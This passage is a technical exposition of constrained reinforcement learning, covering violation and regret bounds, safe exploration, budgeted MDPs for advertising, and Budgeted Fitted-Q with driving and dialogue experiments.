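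A fleet operator responsible only for total collisions might accept cancellation because each cycle averages out to the budget, but later caution doesn't protect the passengers in the first round. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that bounds with cancellation guarantee safety only for the final mixture of policies. They gave the first primal-dual method whose regret and violation, measured without cancellation, both grow more slowly than K.

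The growth was still fast, at about K^0.93, or 380,000 for a million runs, ignoring constants. Other methods achieve √K, or 1,000, but their guarantees apply to an average of policies, not the last one. Zuo and colleagues' method, FlexDOME, has a guarantee for the last policy and keeps the violation total almost constant however long training lasts. It uses a budget tighter than β by a margin that roughly halves each time the number of runs grows 64-fold, and adds a bonus for randomness to damp the oscillation. The margin reduces reward on every run, so regret grows as K^(5/6), or 100,000 for a million runs.

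An "almost constant" bound can still be large, because the proof allows violations throughout an initial period whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps in a run. For five steps, the ninth power is about 2 million. FlexDOME had almost no violations in tests on random problems with 20 states, but Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make it less cautious. The tests therefore support the general design more than the exact formula. These results also assume a small, finite set of states. For larger problems where the agent learns its own features, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves a regret bound that grows as K^(3/4).

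### Staying within budget from the first run

An agent can avoid violations entirely, in expectation, if it starts with a policy known to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on a rule that mixes the safe policy with a new one. If the safe policy costs at most b, and the new one might cost as much as w, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

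(w − β)/(w − b)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most β, even if w is the true cost.

Suppose taking only long gaps is known to cost 1, and β is 2. The car has no data on the policy of taking any gap, which might cause a collision on every trip, so w is 100,000. The rule lets it take any gap on about one trip in 100,000. As the car gathers data, w falls. When w is 10, the car can take any gap on one trip in nine. When w reaches the true cost of 4, it can do so on one trip in three, which is the best mixture.

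This is safe only on average over the random choice. An exploratory trip may be extremely dangerous, and passengers are protected only because such trips are rare.

The safe policy's margin, d = β − b, determines how fast the agent can explore. If the car used following the lorry as its safe policy, d would be 2 instead of 1, and it could explore twice as often. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore begins by searching for a policy with a large margin, staying within budget as it searches, and then uses that policy as its new safe one. Its regret grows as

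√K/ζ + 1/(dζ)

where ζ is the largest margin any policy has. They prove that no algorithm that stays within budget on every run can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The second term comes from starting with a small margin. In the proof, an agent must distinguish two situations where different untested actions are safe. Until it can, it may give these actions a total probability of only about d/ζ. Each try yields information in proportion to ζ², so each run yields about dζ on average, and the agent needs about 1/(dζ) runs. The first term arises because an agent can't tell an action exactly at the budget from one slightly over it, so it has to hold back in both cases.

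### Why strict feasibility needs more samples

When training takes place in a simulator, the main price is the number of runs needed to find a good final policy, called the sample complexity. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two targets. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy's reward may fall short by ε and its cost may exceed the budget by ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may fall short by ε but the cost may not exceed the budget at all. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the required numbers of runs grow as

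- SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

The first matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so a budget that the agent may slightly exceed adds almost nothing to the difficulty. The second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². For runs of 100 steps, this factor is 100 when ζ is 10 and 10,000 when ζ is 1.

The agent needs the extra runs to estimate the cost more precisely. To be sure of meeting the budget, it must aim for β − Δ, where Δ covers its error in estimating the cost. This tighter budget can reduce the reward by up to HΔ/ζ. To keep that loss below ε, Δ must be no more than about ζε/H, and halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many samples. Replacing ε with ζε/H in the first formula gives the second.

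In the running example, lowering the budget from 2 collisions per 100,000 trips adds 4 seconds to each trip for every 0.1 removed. To add no more than 1 second, the designer can lower the budget by at most 0.025. Measuring a collision rate of 2 with a standard error of 0.025 takes 320 million trips. If the designer accepts a standard error of 0.5, 800,000 trips are enough.

The difference is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound on the number of samples needed for strict feasibility, even for an agent with a generative model, a simulator that can try any action from any state on request. Liu and colleagues show that an agent that has to start each run from the beginning needs no more samples than this, up to logarithmic factors.

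Their result does not guarantee that every policy used during training stays within budget. The final policy is a random mixture of all those policies, and their measure of violation lets policies under budget offset those over it, so some may have been far over. Going over budget doesn't matter in a simulator, but the final guarantee then holds only for the simulated traffic, which the self-play tests showed can be a serious limitation.

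A policy trained in simulation can still serve as the initial safe policy for learning on the road, if somebody first verifies its margin below the budget on the road. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, a tester needs about 150,000 trips without a collision. A car whose true rate is 1 per 100,000 has only a 22% chance of completing that many trips without one.

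## The budgeted Markov decision process

All the methods so far train a policy for one budget. If an operator wants at most 1 collision per 100,000 trips instead of 2, somebody has to solve the problem again. A solution at one budget is also of limited help in choosing the budget, because it gives only the reward at that β and, through the multiplier λ, the slope of the reward-cost frontier there. The slope may be different at nearby budgets.

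Boutilier and Lu (2016) introduced the budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP), a constrained MDP solved for every budget in a range, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their application was online advertising, where the cost is the money spent on adverts. Earlier work had found the best way to spend a fixed advertising budget on a customer. Boutilier and Lu wanted to know how large each customer's budget should be, so they needed the value of every budget the advertiser might choose.

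### The value of a state and a budget

In a BMDP, the value function V(s, β) depends on both the state s and the budget β. It is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from s onwards with an expected cost of at most β from s onwards. At the start of a trip behind the lorry, V as a function of β is the reward-cost frontier from the running example. Every state has its own such curve.

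V never decreases as β grows, because any policy within a smaller budget is also within a larger one. V is also concave in β, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. This is because policies can be chosen at random. If a fair coin toss decides between the best policies for budgets of 1 and 3, the expected cost is at most 2 and the expected reward is halfway between V(s, 1) and V(s, 3), so V(s, 2) is at least that high.

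Boutilier and Lu compute V by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of a run. With t decisions left, the agent chooses an action a and a budget β(s′) for each possible next state s′:

V_t(s, β) = max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t−1}(s′, β(s′)) ]

subject to c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′) ≤ β

The agent subtracts the cost of its action from its budget and divides the remainder among the possible next states. A next state can receive more than the remainder if others receive less, because only the average has to stay within β. The constraint above does not discount costs, as in Boutilier and Lu's calculations, but the method also works with discounted costs.

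Every state is assumed to have an action with no cost, so every budget from 0 upwards is feasible. The mountain pass in the earlier example, where 3 collisions per 100,000 trips were unavoidable, would break this assumption. Any division of the budget would then have to give the pass at least 3 collisions per 100,000 trips.

The idea of choosing the next budgets together with the action is older than the BMDP. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, credits it to Chen and Blankenship. In their 2004 method, each action also sets a new cost limit for each possible next state.

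### Dividing a budget between two states

Suppose an action with zero cost and zero reward leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In either state, the agent makes one last choice between a safe action, which also has zero cost and zero reward, and a risky action. The risky action has a cost of 1 in both states, and its reward is 10 in state 1 but only 1 in state 2. The budget for expected cost at the start is 0.5.

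An agent with a budget of 0.5 in one of these states can take the risky act half the time. If both states get 0.5, the agent earns an average of 5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, or 2.75 overall. If state 1 gets a budget of 1 and state 2 gets none, the agent always takes the risky act in state 1 and never in state 2, so it earns 10 on half of all runs, or 5 on average. The expected cost is 0.5 in both cases, because only half of runs reach state 1.

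The table gives the best division for several starting budgets.

| Starting budget | Budget in state 1 | Budget in state 2 | Expected reward | Expected reward with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 4.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

State 1 gets its full budget before state 2 gets anything, because each unit of cost adds 10 to the return in state 1 and only 1 in state 2. At a starting budget of 0.5, any Lagrange multiplier between 1 and 10 leads to the same choices, because the risky act's reward exceeds its penalty in state 1 but not in state 2. An agent trained with such a multiplier divides the budget correctly without calculating how to divide it.

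### Computing the curves

With a finite number of steps left, V is piecewise linear in β, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments joined at corners. A computer can therefore store the whole curve as a list of corners. Boutilier and Lu build the curve for each state from the curves of the possible next states:

1. For one action, pay its cost and start every next state at a budget of 0.
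2. Collect the segments of all the next states' curves. Multiply each segment's width and height by the probability of reaching its state, which leaves the slope unchanged.
3. Join the segments in order of slope, steepest first. The result is the best reward for that action at each budget.
4. Repeat for every action, plot all the corners on one graph, and stretch a string over the top of them. The string is the new curve.

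In the two-state example, step 3 joins a segment of width 0.5 and slope 10 to one of width 0.5 and slope 1, which gives corners at rewards of 0, 5 and 5.5. Boutilier and Lu prove that this greedy order is optimal. It works because the curves are concave, so the agent never has to take a shallow segment before a steeper one on the same curve.

By randomising between two neighbouring corners, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between them. If the budget lies a third of the way from the lower-cost corner to the higher-cost one, the agent follows the higher-cost corner's policy with probability 1/3 and the other policy otherwise. In the running example, the car mixes long gaps with any gap in this way at β = 2. Step 4 discards medium gaps because that policy lies below the line between those two.

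Without randomisation, V is a step function of the budget. For the car, it would rise only at budgets of 1, 2 and 4, so a budget of 1.9 would be worth no more than a budget of 1. Dividing a budget among step functions is much harder than dividing it among concave curves, because the agent can only take whole steps, and the step that adds the most return per unit of budget may not fit. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lets the agent choose future budgets, and finds that each update becomes as hard as the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. To make the updates tractable, it rounds the budgets to a grid. For finite problems, the resulting policy loses no reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount.

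The greedy method avoids this difficulty, but the number of corners still grows. Each step back in time can multiply it by the number of actions times the number of possible next states, which is a factor of ten for a car with five manoeuvres and two possible next states. Boutilier and Lu therefore remove corners where the slope hardly changes or the segments are very short.

They tested this pruning on an invented model of a customer moving from vague interest to a purchase, with 15 states, five levels of advertising and 50 steps. The exact curves had 3,066 segments per state on average and took 1,055 seconds to compute. Mild pruning at every step reduced these to 18 segments and 18 seconds, but the worst error was 4.84, at a point where the true value was 26.61. Pruning for the first 45 steps of the calculation and computing the last five exactly took 29 seconds, with a worst error of 0.21.

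### Carrying the budget forward

To follow the plan, the agent has to remember the budget it assigned to the state it reaches and act within that budget, regardless of the cost it has actually incurred so far. In the two-state example, an agent that arrives in state 2 has incurred no cost and might conclude that it still has a budget of 0.5. If it uses 1 in state 1, as planned, and 0.5 in state 2, its expected cost at the start is 0.75, which is over the budget. The plan can assign a budget of 1 to state 1 only because it assigns 0 to state 2.

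As an earlier section explained, the best policy for a constrained problem can depend on the starting state, so a plan made at the start may look wrong halfway through. Including the budget in the state and carrying it forward resolves this conflict, and Bellman's principle holds again. An agent that started in state 2 with a budget of 0.5 would sometimes take the risky act, but with a budget of 0 it would not. The original plan is optimal for an agent that starts in state 2 with a budget of 0.

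In Haviv's example, the budget carried forward to the decision point is 0.05, the tighter limit that Chong and colleagues calculated. They derived that limit from an optimal plan, whereas solving a BMDP gives the limits and the plan together.

The budget adds only one number to the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) studies problems with a finite number of chance outcomes and shows that adding one such variable makes dynamic programming work again. At a later state, the rest of the plan then solves the constrained problem that starts there, with the carried number as its limit. The paper suggests that this variable is the minimum information needed.

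Osogami and Morimura show that an agent that instead replans at every state, each time with the original limit, can be certain to incur a larger total cost than it would under other policies. Suppose a car faces ten junctions in a row and replans at each one with a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost from there onwards. If it uses the full 0.5 at every junction, its expected total cost is 5.

Subtracting the cost actually incurred would be correct if the limit applied to each run separately. Piunovskiy solves that version by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget doesn't need to be divided among the possible next states, because each has the same amount remaining. In the two-state example, a limit of 0.5 on every run would rule out the risky action completely, and the agent would receive no reward.

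### One pool for many processes

Boutilier and Lu's second contribution is a way to share one budget among many separate processes. An advertiser with 1,000 customers, each in one of 15 states, faces 15¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many for a single constrained MDP. But the customers don't affect one another except by using up the same money. MDPs linked only in this way are called weakly coupled, and Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998), in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, had already split such problems into separate tasks. Boutilier and Lu solve the BMDP for a single customer in advance. They then choose a budget βᵢ for each customer i, who is in state sᵢ, to

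maximise Σ V(sᵢ, βᵢ) subject to Σ βᵢ ≤ B

where B is the whole pool.

If each βᵢ has to be a corner of the customer's curve, this is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one must pick exactly one item from each class without exceeding a total weight limit. Each customer is a class, each corner is an item, the budget at that corner is its weight, and V is its value. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, but it becomes easy if one customer's budget may fall between two corners. Randomisation allows this, because total spending only has to stay within the pool on average.

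The same greedy procedure solves this problem, with customers in place of next states. Every customer starts with a budget of 0. The procedure gives each next piece of budget to the customer whose curve is steepest at their current budget, until the pool runs out. For 1,000 customers this took about 1.5 milliseconds, so an advertiser can try many values of B and see where extra spending stops being worthwhile.

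A fleet operator could divide a budget of expected collisions in the same way. Suppose half the fleet's trips are on the ordinary road behind the lorry and half are on a busier road, where each policy saves half as much time but causes just as many collisions. The budget is 2 collisions per 100,000 trips across the fleet.

- The ordinary road gets the first piece, up to 1 per 100,000 trips there, at a slope of 4.
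- The busier road gets the next piece, also up to 1, at a slope of 2.
- The remainder goes to the ordinary road at a slope of 2/3, which takes it to 3.

The average saving is 3.67 minutes per trip, compared with 3.5 if both roads have a budget of 2. This saves an extra 10 seconds per trip on average, but passengers on the ordinary road face three times the collision rate of passengers on the busier one.

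The greedy division is the best the advertiser can make at the outset, but a policy for the joint problem could do better by reacting to events, for example by moving money set aside for a customer who loses interest to another customer. Boutilier and Lu therefore also tried redividing the remaining pool after every step. *Reoptimization Nearly Solves Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Gast, Gaujal and Yan, 2022) develops a related approach that periodically re-solves a simplified version of the whole problem as a linear programme.

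### The advertising experiment

Boutilier and Lu first simulated 1,000 customers who all began in the first state of the 15-state model. They compared three ways of spending the pool, each starting from the greedy division. The first carries assigned budgets forward as the BMDP policy requires. The second divides the remaining pool again at every step. The third sets aside a fixed sum for each customer, subtracts what the advertiser has spent on them, and chooses actions based on what is left. The table gives the total value to the advertiser minus the cost of the adverts.

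| Pool | Budgets carried forward | Pool divided again at every step | Fixed purse per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |

Carrying budgets forward earned two to three times as much as the fixed purses. With a fixed purse, the advertiser can't spend heavily on the few customers who turn out to be promising, just as the agent with 0.5 in each state couldn't take full advantage of state 1. The returns also diminish, as concavity implies. Raising the pool from 1,000 to 2,000 added about 2.7 per unit of budget, while raising it from 5,000 to 10,000 added about 0.5.

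The drawback is uneven spending. In one run with an average budget of 10 per customer, actual spending averaged 10.01 with a standard deviation of 15.24, and 28.7% of customers cost at least 1.5 times their budget. Over 1,000 customers, the standard deviation of total spending falls to about 5% of the pool, but the total still exceeded the pool in 13 of 30 simulations, by 11.7% in the worst one.

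Dividing the pool again at every step kept spending within the limit in all 100 simulations, with almost no loss of value. This method suits limits on money better than limits on collisions, because a fleet with a pool of 2 expected collisions would have to stop overtaking after the second one, even if its policy was sound and it had just been unlucky.

When Boutilier and Lu spread the customers over 12 states, dividing the budget greedily earned 8% to 13% more than giving everyone the same amount. That gain comes from knowing V for every budget, since solving a separate constrained problem for each customer at a fixed budget doesn't show where extra money would add the most value.

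They also built models from a large advertiser's records of 3.6 million customer histories, containing 10 million events. The larger model had 451,582 states. Even with heavy pruning, each of the 50 steps of the calculation took 1,168 seconds, about 16 hours in total. The next table shows results for 1,000 customers and two small pools.

| Pool | Budgets carried forward | Pool divided again at every step | Fixed purse per customer | Same budget for everyone |
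|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 113,358 | 99,236 | 112,879 | 106,373 |
| 25 | 157,228 | 142,047 | 157,442 | 149,175 |

The greedy division still beat equal budgets by 5% to 7%, but carrying budgets forward now made almost no difference. Dividing the pool again prevented overspending but lost 10% to 12% of the value. Boutilier and Lu explain that customers in this model behave quite randomly and adverts influence them only weakly, so moving money towards promising cases gains little.

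In his talk slides, *Budget Allocation for Sequential Customer Engagement*, Boutilier calls the models built from data unsatisfying. The advertiser's actions in them were hypothetical, the costs of those actions were invented, and the best policy mostly did nothing. The evidence for a large advantage from carrying budgets forward therefore comes from the invented 15-state model. The size of the advantage elsewhere will depend on how much the agent's later actions can change the outcome.

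Both contributions also require a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, conditions that driving among human drivers does not meet. Carrara and colleagues identify these as the two restrictions on earlier methods for solving BMDPs.

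## Learning one policy for all budgets with Budgeted Fitted-Q

Carrara and colleagues' Budgeted Fitted-Q (BFTQ) solves BMDPs without a finite list of states or known transition probabilities. It learns a single budget-conditioned policy, which takes the current budget as an input, from recorded steps. *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2018) introduced an earlier version that used regression trees instead of a neural network.

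### Choosing an action and the next budget

At each step, the policy receives the state s and the current budget β, and outputs an action a and the budget β_a for the next step. Carrara and colleagues treat (s, β) as an enlarged state and (a, β_a) as an enlarged action so they can reuse much of the theory of ordinary MDPs.

In the method of Carrara and colleagues, the operator sets only the first budget, and the policy then picks a new one at every step. The policy has to choose these later budgets so that the expected total cost, counted from the start, stays within the first one.

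As in any BMDP, the best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget. If several policies tie, the best is the one with the lowest expected cost.

BFTQ learns two Q-functions. Q_r(s, a, β_a) is the expected reward of taking action a and continuing with budget β_a, and Q_c(s, a, β_a) is the expected cost of doing so. The budgeted Bellman operator updates both:

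Q_r(s, a, β_a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_r(s′, β_a)

Q_c(s, a, β_a) ← c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_c(s′, β_a)

V_r and V_c are the expected reward and cost of the greedy choice at s′ when the budget there is β_a. This greedy choice is a probability distribution over pairs of an action and a next budget, rather than the single action with the highest Q, as in an ordinary MDP. It has the highest average Q_r of any distribution whose average Q_c is at most β_a. Each update therefore requires solving a small constrained problem for every state and budget.

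### The convex-hull policy

The small problem is easy to solve on a graph. For a given state, each pair (a, β_a) is a point, with Q_c on the horizontal axis and Q_r on the vertical axis.

1. Find the highest point, or the cheapest of the highest if there are several, and remove every point that costs more.
2. Take the upper frontier of the convex hull of the remaining points, which is the shape of a string stretched over the top of them.
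3. Find the two neighbouring corners of the frontier that lie either side of β, with costs q1 and q2.
4. Choose the corner with cost q2 with probability p = (β − q1)/(q2 − q1), and the corner with cost q1 otherwise.

If every corner costs less than β, the policy takes the one with the highest reward. Carrara and colleagues prove that this convex-hull policy solves the small problem exactly. The frontier is concave, so mixing any other pair of points to the same average cost can't give a higher reward.

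For the car behind the lorry, the points are (0, 0) for following, (1, 4) for long gaps, (2, 4.5) for medium gaps and (4, 6) for any gap. Medium gaps lie below the frontier. With β = 2, the neighbouring corners are long gaps and any gap, so

p = (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

and the car takes any gap on one trip in three, as in the linear programme. When it chooses any gap it carries a budget of 4 into the trip, and otherwise a budget of 1, so the average is 2. Another reviewer asked how a budget could lie between two costs if every choice had to respect it. Only the average of the mixture has to respect it.

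The published pseudocode has no case for budgets below the cost of every corner. Read literally, it falls through to its last line and takes the action with the highest reward. Carrara and colleagues assume that every budget is feasible, so this can't happen with exact costs, but it can with learned ones. At β = 0, an estimated cost of 0.01 for every action would trigger the riskiest choice. The 2018 formula picks the lower-cost action in this situation, which is a much safer default.

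### Fitting the Q-functions to recorded steps

Fitted-Q, the method that BFTQ extends, turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. It starts with a batch of recorded steps. For each step, it adds the observed reward to the discounted value of the best next action under its current Q-function. It then trains a model to predict these totals, called targets, and repeats the process with that model as the new Q-function.

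BFTQ adds the cost and the budget:

1. Take a recorded step, in which the agent took action a in state s with next budget β_a, received reward r and cost c, and arrived in s′.
2. Use the current network to estimate Q_r and Q_c at s′ for every action and for each of 101 possible next budgets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.
3. Build the frontier from these points and find the mixture for budget β_a.
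4. Set the reward target to r + γ × (the mixture's reward), and the cost target to c + γ × (the mixture's cost).
5. After doing this for the whole batch, train the network on the targets and start again.

The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it uses the observed s′ in place of the average over next states. However, it has to compute many frontiers. In the driving experiment, with five manoeuvres, each frontier is computed from 505 points, and 15 rounds over 10,000 recorded steps require 150,000 frontiers. Carrara and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck, but each frontier can be computed separately, so they divide the work among processors.

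One network estimates both Q-functions for all actions. Its inputs include the position and velocity of every vehicle. The budget is a single number and might have little influence among these inputs, so an additional layer first expands it into 50 numbers.

The budget affects the agent's choices but not the traffic, so a recorded step is equally valid at any budget. In the earlier version, Carrara and colleagues suggest copying each step with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which turns one recorded step into eleven training examples.

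### Why the updates might not converge

The ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction when γ is below 1. One update shrinks the largest difference between two guesses at the Q-function to at most γ times its size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting guess.

Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted operator lacks this property whenever there are at least two actions. Their counterexample uses two guesses that differ only slightly in cost. The table shows the counterexample for γ = 0.9 and a cost difference of 0.01.

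| Action | First guess (reward, cost) | Second guess (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Risky | 1.11, 0.01 | 1.11, 0.02 |

Under the first guess, a budget of 0.01 allows the risky action and the agent expects a reward of 1.11, while under the second it allows only the safe action and the agent expects 0. Multiplying by γ gives 1 and 0, so one update turns a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1. Using 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would magnify the difference 10,000 times, so there is no general limit on the magnification.

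The problem arises because the frontier is steep, with an extra 0.01 of cost adding 1.11 of reward. The proof means that the usual guarantee that the updates converge to a unique fixed point no longer holds, but it doesn't show that BFTQ diverges on any particular task.

Carrara and colleagues conjectured that the operator is a contraction on smooth Q-functions. A Q-function is smooth in this sense if, for any two choices in the same state, the rewards differ by at most L times the difference in cost, where L is less than 1/γ − 1. In their proof sketch, if two Q-functions differ by at most R, their frontiers also lie within R of each other. Moving a frontier sideways by R changes its height at a given budget by at most LR, and moving it up or down by R adds at most R. The rewards at that budget therefore differ by at most (1 + L)R. The update reduces this bound to γ(1 + L)R, which is less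 than R because L is less than 1/γ − 1.

A reviewer complained that the paper presented this result only as a conjecture, and later raised the paper's score because of a new theorem. Leurent states the result as a theorem in his thesis, but warns that the updates could diverge if the true Q-function is too steep. He suggests regularisation, which encourages smoothness by penalising large network weights. The strength of the regularisation was decisive in the dialogue experiment below.

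The theorem's assumptions are strong, as Carrara and colleagues say in their talk. With γ = 0.9, L has to be below 0.11. With γ = 1, which they used in two of their three experiments, no positive L is small enough. The driving task violates the condition for any L, because driving fast and driving slowly in one's own lane both have zero cost but earn different rewards. The updates still converged in all three experiments, so something other than this theorem must explain why.

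### One budget for every next state

A separate problem is what the updates converge to. Boutilier and Lu give each possible next state its own budget, which requires sorting the next states. Carrara and colleagues point out that this is impossible with continuous states, so their policy outputs a single β_a that applies whichever next state the agent reaches. The following criticism is our own and does not appear in the published reviews.

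In the two-state example from the previous section, a risky action with a cost of 1 earns 10 in state 1 but only 1 in state 2. With a starting budget of 0.5, the best plan takes that action only in state 1 and earns 5.

Under the budgeted operator, however, the greedy policy takes the risky action with probability β_a in both states, whatever β_a the agent chooses, because that earns the most in each state for the given budget. The expected cost is β_a and the expected reward is 5.5 × β_a. A budget of 0.5 gives 2.75, and so does tossing a coin between next budgets of 0 and 1. This matches the result for equal budgets in the earlier table and is little more than half of what the agent could earn.

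Carrara and colleagues claim that the greedy policy is optimal in every state at every budget. Their definition of optimality counts only the expected cost from the state in question, so the best expected reward at the start with a budget of 0.5 is 5, and the claim is false in this example. No policy that passes on a single budget can be optimal at the start and in both later states, because to earn 5 it would have to carry a budget of 1 into state 2 and leave it unspent, which is not optimal in state 2.

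The proof appears to go wrong where it moves the maximisation inside the average over next states. That move is valid in an ordinary MDP, where the agent can make the best choice in each state separately, but under a budget, spending in one state reduces what the agent may spend in another.

The error costs reward, not safety. With exact Q-functions, the greedy policy's expected cost still stays within β. In some problems it costs nothing at all:

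- If each action leads to only one next state, there is nothing to divide. The small example that Carrara and colleagues used in 2018 to explain the method is of this kind. They noted there that splitting the constrained problem into separate parts was still a conjecture for general BMDPs with loops. The two-state example has no loops, so randomness alone is enough to break it.
- If spending in a state earns nothing, the rule that ties go to the lower cost leaves the budget unspent there. Suppose the risky action earned 0 in state 2. The agent could then pass on a budget of 1, spend it only in state 1, and earn the full 5.

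The second exception is fragile. If the risky action earned 0.01 in state 2 instead of 0, the greedy policy would spend there again, and the total would drop from 5 to about 2.5. A neural network's errors could easily be that large.

Training with a multiplier doesn't have this weakness, since any λ between 1 and 10 leads to the best plan in the two-state example. On similar tasks, a set of policies trained with different multipliers should beat BFTQ by a wide margin. The experiments below compare the two approaches, but on other tasks.

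### Exploring at every level of caution

BFTQ can learn only about situations in its batch. Fitted-Q agents often collect data by following their current best policy and sometimes acting at random, with random actions becoming rarer over time. If "best" means the highest reward regardless of cost, most of the data will come from aggressive behaviour, and the network will have few examples of how to act when an operator sets a small budget.

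In Carrara and colleagues' risk-sensitive exploration, each run starts with a budget drawn uniformly from the whole range. The agent then either follows the current BFTQ policy or picks an action and a next budget at random, with the next budget no larger on average than the current one. BFTQ relearns its policy after each part of the batch, so later runs provide examples of increasingly good behaviour across the range of budgets.

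They tested this in a small maze with two corridors. One had high rewards and high costs, and the other had low rewards and no cost. In both, the most rewarding cell was at the far end, so the agent had to explore deeply to find it. Risk-neutral exploration went almost entirely down the risky corridor, and the policy trained on its data did badly at small budgets. Risk-sensitive exploration covered both corridors, and Leurent reports better performance across all budgets. As the budget rose, the agent shifted gradually from the safe corridor to the risky one by randomising between them, whereas a deterministic policy would have had to choose one.

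Both methods used 5,000 recorded steps, with four training runs each. The maze was built to make the difference between them visible, so the size of the improvement in other tasks is unknown.

Despite its name, risk-sensitive exploration doesn't directly limit the risk the agent takes while it learns. The condition on random choices applies to the next budget, which is just a number the agent passes to itself. A car with a budget of 0 can still pull into the opposite lane at random and record a next budget of 0.

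### One model against ten multipliers

The main experiments compare BFTQ with Fitted-Q policies trained on the reward r − λc. Each value of the multiplier λ needs its own policy, so Carrara and colleagues trained ten Fitted-Q policies for every BFTQ policy. A designer then has to run each Fitted-Q policy many times and measure its cost to find out which multiplier suits which budget. BFTQ is meant to make that calibration unnecessary.

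The 2018 paper shows how hard it can be to calibrate the multiplier. An agent had to cross 30 randomly generated worlds in which a quarter of the cells were holes. Falling into a hole ended the run and cost 1, so the expected cost was the probability of falling. Multipliers of 1 and 10 gave risky policies, and multipliers of 100 and 10,000 gave extremely cautious ones. Carrara and colleagues conclude that it seems impossible to find a multiplier for a budget such as 0.3, although they report no results for multipliers between 10 and 100. BFTQ stayed within its budgets and used nearly all of each one up to about 0.67. Larger budgets had no further effect, because more risk no longer helped the agent reach the goal.

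#### Spoken dialogue

The dialogue system must fill in a form with three entries, such as the area, price range and type of food for a restaurant booking. It can ask the user to speak, but it misunderstands 60% of spoken answers. It can also ask the user to type on a numeric keypad, which causes no errors but annoys people, so the simulated user hangs up with probability 0.25. The system earns a reward for completing the form correctly and incurs a cost if the user hangs up. A dialogue lasts at most ten turns.

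Carrara and colleagues publish two sample dialogues by the same policy. With a budget of 0, the system never asks the user to use the keypad. It keeps repeating the question whose answer is least certain until it runs out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, it starts with spoken questions, then asks for keypad input when one answer remains uncertain and again each time the user rejects its summary. The user hangs up at the third keypad request.

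If each request has a 0.25 chance of ending the call, the total chance of a hang-up is 0.25 after one request, 0.44 after two and 0.58 after three. With a budget of 0.5, the policy can therefore make the third request only some of the time, or only in dialogues that go badly. The single sample isn't enough to tell whether it does this, but in the tests the average cost stayed within the budget at every level. BFTQ's rewards were almost as high as those of the ten multiplier policies.

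#### Driving on a two-way road

The driving task uses *highway-env*, a simulator that Leurent helped to develop. The car drives for 15 seconds on a road with one lane in each direction and two to six other vehicles, some moving slowly ahead and some oncoming. The other drivers' behaviour varies at random. The reward is proportional to the car's speed. The cost is 1/15 for each second in the opposite lane, so the total cost is the share of time spent there. The cost doesn't include collisions, and the published curves plot reward only against this share, so they don't show how often the car crashed.

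The budget changes how the car drives. With a budget of 1, it moves into the opposite lane at once and passes everything at full speed, swerving to avoid oncoming traffic. With 0.2, it sometimes overtakes but quickly returns to its own lane. With 0, it stays in its lane and drives slowly, at least in the published videos.

With a budget of 0, the measured average cost was still about 0.1, or 1.5 seconds out of 15 on the wrong side of the road. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimated costs, caused by learning from sampled next states and by the network's approximation errors. The greedy step may make the underestimation worse, because it favours choices with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, and so tends to select those whose costs the network has underestimated the most. Errors also cannot cancel out at a budget of 0, because no run can have a negative cost.

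Discounting makes the driving budget harder to interpret as well. Carrara and colleagues describe it as the maximum share of time in the opposite lane, but they trained with γ = 0.9, which gives later seconds less weight. If the car makes one decision per second, driving in the opposite lane for the first three seconds of a run has a discounted cost of 0.18, the same as doing so for the last eight. A budget of 0.2 would allow either. Staying in that lane for the whole run would have a discounted cost of only 0.53, so budgets above that would not restrict the car at all.

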